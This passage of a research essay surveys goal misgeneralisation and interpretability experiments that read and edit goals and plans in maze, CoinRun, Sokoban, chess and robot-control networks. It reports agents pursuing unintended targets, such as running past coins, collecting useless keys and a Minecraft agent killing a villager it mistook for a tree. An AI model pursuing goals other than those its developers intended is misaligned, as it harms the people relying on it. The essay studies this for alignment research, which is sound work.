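They also tried to change the model's behaviour by inserting activations from grids in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This worked only when they changed every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model evidently had information about the goal's location, but they did not find a single place where they could edit it.

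Arghal and colleagues also put a key in some grids that had no door, where it was useless. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its bad moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association could work as a false belief that the key was needed to reach the goal, or as an attraction to keys that competed with the goal, and the moves alone are compatible with both. If a probe found that the model represented a locked door where there was none, that would favour the false belief, and correcting the representation should then make the model ignore the key.

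## Maze and CoinRun agents that learned a different target from the intended one

Several years earlier, a much smaller network had similarly learned to pursue keys. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to open chests in a maze. Each chest took one key, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying.

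Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in situations unlike its training but appears to pursue something other than what the reward function rewarded. They contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. In their slides, they illustrate a failure of capability by changing the contrast of the images an agent receives.

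### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. They changed the game so that the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They trained the agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles competently.

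An agent that ignored the coin would still sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The real agent reached the end without touching the coin less often than this comparison predicted, so the coin probably had a slight influence on it. They also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving the coin in only 2 per cent of levels made the agents run past it far less often, and moving it in more levels reduced this further.

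A few informative training levels were enough to produce roughly the intended behaviour, even though countless other policies would collect the coin in those levels and do something else in new ones. Anyone who expects training to produce an arbitrary goal that fits the training levels has to explain this result. But Langosco and colleagues trained each agent separately, so the result shows how training data affect what an agent pursues and gives no evidence that anyone could replace a trained agent's goal.

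A developer may not know which levels would be informative. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this using regret, the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score. An agent that runs to the usual place has high regret on the levels where the reward is somewhere else, so a training method that searches for high-regret levels should find them. One of the study's test environments is a rebuilt version of Langosco and colleagues' maze, with cheese in one corner.

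### Whether the CoinRun agent had a goal

The natural description of the CoinRun agent is that it has the right skills and the wrong goal. In some agents, the skills and the goal would also be separate parts. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a planner with one model that predicts results and another that scores them. Better predictions would reduce the planner's blunders, but could make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing if its scores were biased.

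Nobody built the CoinRun agent with a separate goal component, and a habit could explain its behaviour equally well. An agent that always moved right and jumped over obstacles would finish most levels without representing the end of the level as a target. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues helps distinguish these possibilities.

Langosco and colleagues trained a network with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and helps to train the actor. The two share most of their layers. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which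 it got that far.

If the agent had been aiming for the wall, it should have stopped there. "Move right" fits the results better, but a goal of moving right is hard to distinguish from a habit of moving right. Armstrong's criterion, that an agent with a goal reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, doesn't help much here because every level starts at the left.

The experiment also rules out the critic, an obvious candidate for a separable goal component. The critic is the only part of the network explicitly trained to score situations, but the finished agent doesn't use those scores to choose actions, so changing them would not change how it plays.

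Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal definition, which compares two explanations of a path: an agent heading for some goal, or a "device" following a fixed rule that maps what it senses to an action. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the test environment and the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does. They tried this definition on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The middle columns of the table give −log *p*, so a lower number means the path is more probable under that explanation.

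| Path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| At random, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly separates goal misgeneralisation, in the second row, from a failure of capability, in the third. However, the devices sense only what kind of square is directly ahead of them. A stored list of one move per square would contain no goal, but it could produce the path in the second row exactly, and the method would classify it as an agent. So the definition identifies behaviour that is easy to summarise with a goal, whatever produces it. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a network searches using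 an objective of its own.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats the division between the two kinds of failure as a reasonable description of behaviour, but shows that they can have a common cause. It studies agents that propose their own targets and estimate whether they can reach them, so choosing a target is partly a matter of skill. Correcting mistaken estimates reduces both kinds of failure, because the agent chooses fewer bad targets and knows better how to reach good ones.

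### Cheese outside the corner

Langosco and colleagues trained another set of agents to find cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner later went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at a random place in a larger region around the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these agents, trained with a region of five squares by five. The agent was a 3.5-million-parameter network that received an image of the whole maze at every step.

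Mini and colleagues tested this network in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside the training region, each with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances together predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. It was more likely to succeed when the cheese was closer to the corner or to the fork. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese seemed to matter even after accounting for the number of steps, although only the number of steps would affect an agent whose goal was to reach the cheese quickly.

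This behaviour doesn't fit a single wrong goal. The team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, points out that going to the corner region would not have earned the full reward in training, because the agent still had to find the cheese inside it. Going to the cheese would have earned the full reward, but the agent doesn't reliably do that either. In one maze it passed within three squares of the cheese and continued to the corner. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, concludes that the network learned several goals, each stronger in certain situations.

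More recent work suggests that agents like this can still have fairly consistent preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some had one target throughout training, and others had a second target in a later stage. Brown and Young then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

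They tested whether one score per object could explain these choices. If *s*(*A*) is the score of object *A*, the model says that the probability of choosing *A* over *B* is

1/(1 + e^(−(*s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*)))).

If *A* scores one point more than *B*, and *B* one point more than *C*, an agent should choose *A* over *B* 73 per cent of the time, *B* over *C* equally often, and *A* over *C* 88 per cent of the time. Nothing in training required the agents to be consistent in this way. But scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

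The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents remained attracted to features of the first target after training on a second target that lacked them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the others. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a model with only a few variables. These results give some support to the idea that a goal learned early can survive later training, although later training still altered the agents' preferences. But the scores summarise behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them inside the networks.

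### Drawing the agent to a chosen place

Mini and colleagues studied a 128-channel layer about halfway through their network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By looking at these grids, they found eleven channels whose activations moved when the cheese moved. In channel 55, for example, the activations were positive near the cheese and negative elsewhere.

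To test whether the network used this information, they ran it on one maze but replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from a second maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly by carrying the cheese's location, but they also carried something else.

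Without further training, Mini and colleagues then set one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a large positive value. The agent often found its way through the corridors to the corresponding part of the maze, including places where it would not otherwise have gone. In some cases it walked past real cheese to get there.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the maze, edited the network to target each square in turn, and calculated the probability that the agent would take the direct path there. Longer paths are naturally less probable, so they converted this into an average per step. If the probabilities of the correct moves are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

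(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores can look more impressive than they are. If every correct move had a probability of 0.695, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only 2.6 per cent of the time, though its true success rate would be higher because it can also arrive after a wrong turn. In the discussion of the blog post, Turner roughly estimated, without running the numbers, that in the largest mazes the agent would reach targets in the top left 50 per cent of the time and targets in the bottom right 14 per cent of the time.

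The edit increased the probability of reaching targets at every distance from the path to the top-right corner, but it worked worst for targets far from that path. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. This comparison helps check the agent's competence because the maze and the destination are the same with real cheese as with an edit. The edited agent could still reach many of the new destinations, but it reached them less reliably than when real cheese was there. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they did not find.

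Another study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), found channels in a later layer that seem to represent moves. A high total in channel 121 means roughly "go up". When the cheese was in the training region, it was almost always up from the agent if the total was high. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95 per cent of the mazes with a high total, usually missing the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting channel 121 to zero increased the share in which the agent found it from 40 to 52 per cent.

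The study's hypothesis is that many components each push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and the last layers add them up. This resembles Carlsmith's tangle of heuristics and supports the view that the agent learned habits. However, any network that selects "up" must represent that move near its output, even if an explicit goal produced the choice, so finding these channels in a late layer doesn't rule out something more like a goal in an earlier one.

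### Editing a goal or a belief

Editing channel 55 changes where the agent goes but may not change its goal. If the channel represents where the cheese is, the edited agent may still be looking for cheese, but in the wrong place, like Levine's pizza drone.

One way to separate these possibilities is to suppose that the cheese attracts the agent with strength *v* × *f*(*d*), where *v* is how much cheese matters to the agent, *d* is the distance to where the network represents the cheese, and *f* decreases with distance. Changing *v* would edit the agent's goal, and changing the represented location would edit a belief. Either change could make an agent ignore the cheese in front of it. If someone then moved the cheese, an agent with *v* = 0 would still ignore it, but an agent that had lost only its information about one location would go to the cheese in its new location.

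Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments comes close to this test. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it throughout the maze made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but two results suggest that the edit mostly hid the cheese at one location and left the agent's interest in cheese intact. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image, though in a few it did not.

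The same explanation fits channel 55. Copying its activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place made the network behave as if the cheese were in that place. The edited agent sometimes ignored its new target, just as the original agent sometimes ignored real cheese. If the edit had replaced the goal of finding cheese with the goal of reaching a chosen square, we would have no particular reason to expect the agent to keep this weakness.

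A reader of the blog post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation when it might just encode a belief about the cheese. Turner replied that motivations must ultimately consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations. Turner used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the agent to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. Changing the target's location does change that part. Another reply pointed out that the channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze, so each channel may activate a slightly different tendency to pursue cheese.

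Turner's definition is reasonable, but it uses one name for both the agent's goal and its information about the world, and we can't tell whether the goal is a separable component without distinguishing the two. The reader explained that the distinction matters in practice. If an agent cares about only one object, controlling where it believes the object is amounts to controlling where it goes. But a more capable agent makes complicated plans, and no one could reliably make it put the red balls in the blue basket by giving it false beliefs. Turner agreed, and added that retargeting an advanced AI from the inside didn't seem very practical anyway.

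The maze network therefore passes the first of the three tests as far as the cheese's location is concerned, but nobody has read from the network how much the cheese matters to it compared with the corner. It partly passes the second and third tests if any change of destination counts as a change of goal, but these experiments give little evidence that anyone changed the kind of thing the network pursues.

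A second vector is the best candidate for a real change of goal. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that the agent could get further into the top-right corner, and took the difference in activations between the two versions. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, and it often worked in other mazes. They suggest that it increases the corner's priority. But the vector came from a change in the maze, so it might equally represent an open path to the corner. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there, which is surprising if it represents how much the corner matters.

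Researchers can also confuse goals and beliefs without editing anything. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which players collect wood by hitting trees. The agent punched a villager to death when the villager, dressed in brown, stood still under green leaves. Jucys and colleagues explain that the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk, and they call this goal misgeneralisation. But if their explanation is right, the agent was still trying to collect wood and had a false belief about what was in front of it.

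### An agent with several targets

An agent that pursues several kinds of object is a better test, because a researcher can try to change which kind it pursues while every object stays where it is. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes such an agent. It learned a game in which it had to collect blue, green and red keys in that order, opening a lock with each, before reaching a gem. The test maze was a cross with no locks and one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials.

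The thesis found that separate channels in the network's first layer detected particular objects, such as the blue key. In later layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different overall levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one of these later layers made the agent go to the green key first in 94 per cent of trials. So after the edit, the agent was as good at reaching the new target as it had been at reaching the old one in the same maze. Judged by the three tests, this is a much better result than Mini and colleagues obtained with their maze network.

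It worked less well for some targets. Subtracting 5.8 in the same layer sent the agent to the red key in only 52 per cent of trials, and the best result for the gem, from an edit to the first layer, was 50 per cent. The edits also pushed activations outside their normal range, and it was hard to predict which number would select which object. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which calculates the edit from the behaviour the researcher wants. The paper tests it on an agent trained only to reach a goal by either of two routes, and the edit is meant to make the agent prefer one route without changing its destination.

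Even the switch from the blue key to the green one may have been a change of belief. The key-collecting agent's activations normally rise as it collects each object, so adding a constant makes them look like those from later in the game. The network may have gone to the green key because its activations indicated that it already had the blue one, in which case its overall aim of collecting the objects in sequence would be unchanged.

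A further experiment in the thesis suggests that the distinction between belief and value may not apply cleanly to this network. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero once it has collected the object there. When the researcher set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, the agent always went to the fourth, whichever objects the other three contained. The activations could represent a belief that there is something left to collect in a place, or something closer to a value, that the place is worth visiting. If the network stores only a combination of the two, as an agent might store only the products of probability and utility, there is no separate goal at that point in the network to replace.

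## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

Researchers found parts of the maze network that affected where it went, but they never fully explained how it chose a route. Much more is known about a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers can read its plans before it carries them out, change those plans, and trace much of the computation that produces them. This makes it a good network in which to look for a representation of the plans' goal.

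### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Any box can go on any target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a box in the wrong corridor can cut the player off from the rest of the level. The network was trained on levels with four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The usual reward is 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a penalty of 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

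*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced this type of network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its designers gave it no planning algorithm and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to produce planning if planning helped. The main version in later studies has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that lines up with the board. The network keeps activations from one move to the next, so it can keep developing a plan as it plays.

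A DRC solves more levels when it gets extra time in the form of thinking steps, in which researchers show it the same position again and ignore the moves it chooses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps at the start raised the network's success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7 percentage points, to about 81 per cent. The extra time helped mainly by preventing the network from putting its first boxes on targets too early and blocking the others. The network often gained time on its own by walking in a circle before it touched a box, although every step carried a penalty of 0.1. Six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the circles in its first five moves.

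A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a blog post about this work, asked whether the network used the time to search or just to analyse the picture more thoroughly. The network's behaviour is compatible with both, so answering the question required examining its internals.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square of the board, and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe's input was only one layer's 32 activations for that square, and its output was up, down, left, right or never.

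The right answers depend on what the agent will do during the rest of the level. Probes given the raw input instead of the activations did far worse, so the network had evidently worked out this information itself. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, which suggests the network stores each piece of the plan at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

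Bush and colleagues then watched the arrows change from tick to tick. Paths grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the initial plan sent a box down a short corridor towards a target, but the box would have blocked the corridor and stopped the agent from getting behind it to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. When they made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, the plan predicted the agent's eventual actions with steadily increasing accuracy. This is good evidence that the network uses at least some of the extra time to improve its plan.

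To change a plan, they added a probe's coefficients for one answer to the activations at a chosen square. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. In each level, they added the coefficients for "never" at squares along the short route, and those for the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with edits that added random vectors for comparison.

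| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, using the probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random direction | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, using the probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

So the network kept its skill after the edits, and it was following the plans that the probes read. But in every successful trial it still put all the boxes on targets, so the edits had given it a different plan for the same aim.

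In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on 24,000 cases from difficult levels. If *h* is the list of activations and *p* is the probe's list of coefficients, they raised the probe's score *p·h* to a chosen level *α* with the smallest possible change:

*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, *α* − *p·h*)/|*p*|².

Editing the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases, or 82.5 per cent if an edit counted as successful when any of the three alternative directions worked. The network seemed to resist pushes that would obviously leave the box stuck. Editing the agent's direction worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases, or 20.7 per cent by the looser measure, so the plan seems to be mainly about the boxes.

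When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually abandoned the inefficient plan they had given it and made a better one. They note that they edited only one square at a time, so parts of the old plan may have survived elsewhere. But the switch is also what we would expect if the edits changed the plan but not whatever makes the network prefer one plan to another.

### How the network builds a plan

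In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the weights as well as the activations. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, the path channels, carry the plan. Many path channels represent a single direction. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means a box will move right from there. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

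Removing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

1. Weights that process the picture start short pieces of path near the boxes and targets. The pieces lead away from the boxes and towards the targets.
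2. Other weights extend each piece one square at a time, both forward and backward. The weights for going straight are stronger than the weights for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't go any further in a straight line.
3. Negative signals at walls, boxes and targets stop the paths from growing past them.
4. If a path reaches a dead end, the negative signal spreads back along it and weakens it, which allows another branch to grow.
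5. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.
6. The network copies the boxes' paths into the channels for the agent's movements, adds a path for the agent to reach the box, and extracts the next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by altering the network. When they made the negative signals at a dead end positive, the network planned a route through the wall. When they deleted the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active. They also found similar channels and weights in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points. The account is still incomplete, because they could not interpret 21 of the channels and don't know what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

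Their account also explains why the network fails on some large levels. The signals fade as a path gets longer. If a signal kept 80 per cent of its strength at each square, for example, only 3.5 per cent would remain after 15 squares. If it kept 1.2 times as much at each square, or 96 per cent, 54 per cent would remain. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update the plan by 1.2, the network could solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas before it had failed on any larger than 15 by 15. A factor of 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop on one very large level. So they could improve the network's skill without changing its aim, whereas exchanging a goal would change the aim and keep the skill.

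### Plans, pairings, estimates and aims

The plan is clearly a distinct representation, since researchers can read and change it. Three other things could be called the network's goal: the pairing of each box with a particular target, an estimate of how well the level is going, and the general aim of getting boxes onto targets.

There is only weak evidence that the network separately represents which box goes with which target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained one probe to identify the box that the agent would move next and another to identify the target it would fill next. Their F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and missed cases, were 74.2 per cent for the box and 54.3 per cent for the target, compared with 86.4 per cent for the direction in which boxes would move. Using the box and target probes to edit the network had the intended effect in only about 5 per cent of cases.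 The probes covered only the next delivery, so they could have missed a complete list of pairings. But on the 2025 account, the network doesn't need such a list, because it handles each box separately and can pair it with a target by connecting their paths. In one level, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, which would be surprising if the network had a list of pairings.

Like the CoinRun agent, the network has a critic that predicts future reward. A probe with access to a whole layer reproduced 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in the critic's output. The researchers think the probe was probably counting the squares the agent still had to visit, a number that almost determines the expected reward. But neither agent's play depends on its critic.

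Nobody has found a separate representation of the network's general aim of pushing boxes onto targets. Eight channels mainly mark the positions of targets, and some of them also mark boxes or the agent. Removing one of these channels changed what happened in 18 of 20 levels, so the information matters, but a network that avoided targets would need it too. This network seems to push boxes towards targets because of how its weights start paths at boxes and targets, join them up and turn the result into moves. As far as researchers understand it, the aim is built into this planning computation.

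The network's preference for short routes shows how this can happen. Training penalised every step, and the network normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, without comparing their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7. When they started the network with both routes two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one, because that route happened to arrive with a stronger activation. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. An engineer could not make the network prefer long routes by reversing the sign of a number for length, because the network has no such number.

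Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. They treat the strength of a path's activations as the value the network assigns to that path, because strong paths suppress weak ones. In 2024, they had concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. The competition between paths is good evidence that it does something close to this. But the same activations represent both the path and its value, so the network has no separate criterion that someone could replace while keeping the paths. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues more cautiously call what they found "sort of a value function".

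### Whether one change could give it another aim

If the network's goal were to keep boxes off targets, it could succeed by standing still. A fair test would start with boxes on the targets and require careful planning to move them off, or give the network new destinations that were just as hard to reach.

Sobal and colleagues could make their planner evade a pursuer by reversing one sign. The Sokoban network has no obvious equivalent. Reversing the signals that start paths at the targets would disrupt the backward half of the search, but paths would still grow from the boxes. Reversing the competition between directions would make the network favour its weaker paths. Either change would probably make the network plan badly rather than avoid targets skilfully. Someone could instead edit the channels that mark the targets so that they mark other squares. If that worked, it would resemble moving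 the cheese signal in the maze network, and the new behaviour could come from a false belief about where the targets were. The edit would also conflict with the real picture, which feeds into every layer.

Changing the weights that process the input is more promising. Bush and colleagues' network receives seven numbers for each square. If each number stands for one kind of square, an engineer could swap the weights for an empty target with those for empty floor, and the weights for a box or agent on a target with those for a box or agent on floor. A box on a target would then affect the network as a misplaced box does now, and the network might push it off. This small change would be confined to the input weights and would leave the planner itself the same.

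However, the edited network would behave on a real board exactly as the original would on a board where targets and floor had changed places. We could describe this as a new aim or as a permanent mistake about which squares are targets, and the network's behaviour would not show which description is right. The network might also lose its skill, because the board would seem to have dozens of targets, with most boxes already on one. And the method could only give the network aims that involve pushing boxes onto some kind of square, so it could not make the network arrange the boxes in a line, for instance.

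Nobody seems to have published an attempt to change this network's goal. *Pacing Outside the Box* describes understanding and modifying the goals of such networks as part of a longer-term research agenda, and the 2025 study ends with the hope that researchers will be able to find and correct the goals of language-model agents that search internally.

Other Sokoban programs have an aim that is easy to change because their developers made it an input. *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks* (2025) describes an agent that receives a starting position, a target position and a flag. If the flag is 0, the agent's task is to get as close as possible to the target position, and if it is 1, as far away as possible. To solve an ordinary level, the developers supply a target position with every box in its place and set the flag to 0. A program can therefore be good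 at Sokoban and have an aim that can be exchanged, but this agent's task was defined from the start to include both approaching a position and moving away from it, whereas the DRC learned only to put boxes on targets.

Research on chess suggests that even a successful change to a network's planning might not fully redirect its behaviour. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the program Leela Chess Zero. In some positions, its choice of move depended heavily on activations at the squares of later moves, and parts of the network carried information between the squares of earlier and later moves. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead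 behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varied greatly with the position. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles that the network "forgets", and concluded that its learned preferences for certain moves can override its look-ahead. If someone gave the look-ahead a new target, those preferences would still favour moves that had been useful for winning.

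## Robot controllers and language-model agents that are given a goal as an instruction

The Sokoban network has no input that specifies a goal, but many newer systems do. The same weights produce different behaviour when a person writes "put the bowl on the stove" or "go to the goal square". If changing the instruction changes what the system does, some of its activations must encode the difference. It is less clear how separate those activations are from the skill the system uses to achieve the goal.

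*CT-VAM* (2026), which describes a robot controller, defines one kind of separation precisely. The system first converts the instruction *L* into a compact code *G*. The code is "control-sufficient" if the instruction gives no further information about the next action *A* once the controller has *G* and its current observation *O*:

*p*(*A* | *G*, *O*, *L*) = *p*(*A* | *G*, *O*).

A controller could meet this condition without having any general skill. In CT-VAM's implementation, *G* only identifies a task on a list. A network trained on ten tasks might store ten unrelated behaviors and use *G* to select one. Changing *G* would then make it perform a different task competently, but only one it had already learned. Carlsmith's goal slot requires more, because the same engine has to serve each goal.

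### Twenty dimensions in a robot controller

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five of them in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. Their most detailed results are about π0.5, a three-billion-parameter model with two connected parts. A vision-language model processes the images and the instruction, and an 18-layer "action expert" produces the movements.

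Grant and colleagues used a set of simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. They looked for weighted sums of the activations in the expert's last layer that distinguished four of the tasks. These sums identified the task 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The 20 most informative of the layer's 1,024 dimensions were enough to identify the goal, and they overlapped very little with the dimensions that most affected the arm's movement.

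The researchers then had the robot carry out one task while they replaced some of these activations with values from another task. When they replaced all 1,024, success at the original task fell from 100 per cent to 0 in four of five pairs of tasks. When they replaced only the 20 goal dimensions, success stayed at 100 per cent in three pairs and was 67 per cent in a fourth. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that the goal is separable from movement, but say it does not show direct control over which goal the robot pursues.

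Even the more modest conclusion is doubtful. Replacing 15 dimensions that encode movement had much the same effect as replacing the 20 that identify the goal, so the robot's success after the goal edit may show only that the network still works after small changes. The robot also kept completing its original task, which it should not have done if those 20 dimensions determined its goal. And because the last layer comes just before the output and different tasks involve different movements, a probe could identify the task there even if an earlier layer had already determined what the robot would do.

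### Replaying a movement

A much larger edit did redirect the robot. At every step, Grant and colleagues replaced the activations for the planned movements in the expert's last two layers with activations recorded during another task. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated episodes, π0.5 moved more like the robot in the recording than like one doing the task in front of it. They repeated the experiment on a real arm after moving the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's original position and closed its gripper there, even if nothing was there to grasp.

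An agent with a new goal would have gone to the object. Grant and colleagues conclude that the network has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates, but this edit would produce the same result in a network that tracked objects perfectly, because it overwrites the network so close to its output that the camera images can hardly affect the movement. In simulation, when Grant and colleagues also reused the random noise that the model starts from when generating movements, the output was exactly the recorded action. Without the edit, the arm did reach the moved object when instructed to.

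Other evidence supports their conclusion better. They cite a benchmark in which moving objects reduced π0.5's success rate from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent. In their own tests, changing the object named in the instruction had no significant effect on where the arm ended up. When they told the model not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a linear probe could identify the type of instruction the model had received with over 99 per cent accuracy, so the model had this information but often made little use of it.

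An empty instruction lowered π0.5's success rate more when tasks shared a scene. The rate fell from 92.6 to 5.8 per cent on those tasks, and from 91.0 to 31.6 per cent on tasks where the scene usually made the goal clear.

### Supplying a goal without an instruction

Grant and colleagues ran a better test of control in the vision-language part. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, and tried to supply the goal by editing activations. Let *h*ᵢ be the activations at position *i* in the text. For each task, they calculated the average difference *d* between the activations with the true instruction and those with the filler, and added it at every position:

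*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + *ρ*|*h*ᵢ| *d*/|*d*|,

where *ρ* sets the strength of the edit. This worked in π0.5. In the other four models, the table shows the results of adding a separate difference at each position. The figures are success rates in per cent at the chosen task.

| Model | Filler only | Filler and edit | Filler and random edit | True instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8 | 75 | 4 | 93 |
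| SmolVLA | 0 | 52 | 0 | 92 |
| X-VLA | 2 | 56 | 3 | 96 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 | 93 | 10 | 91 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20 | 27 | 20 | 100 |

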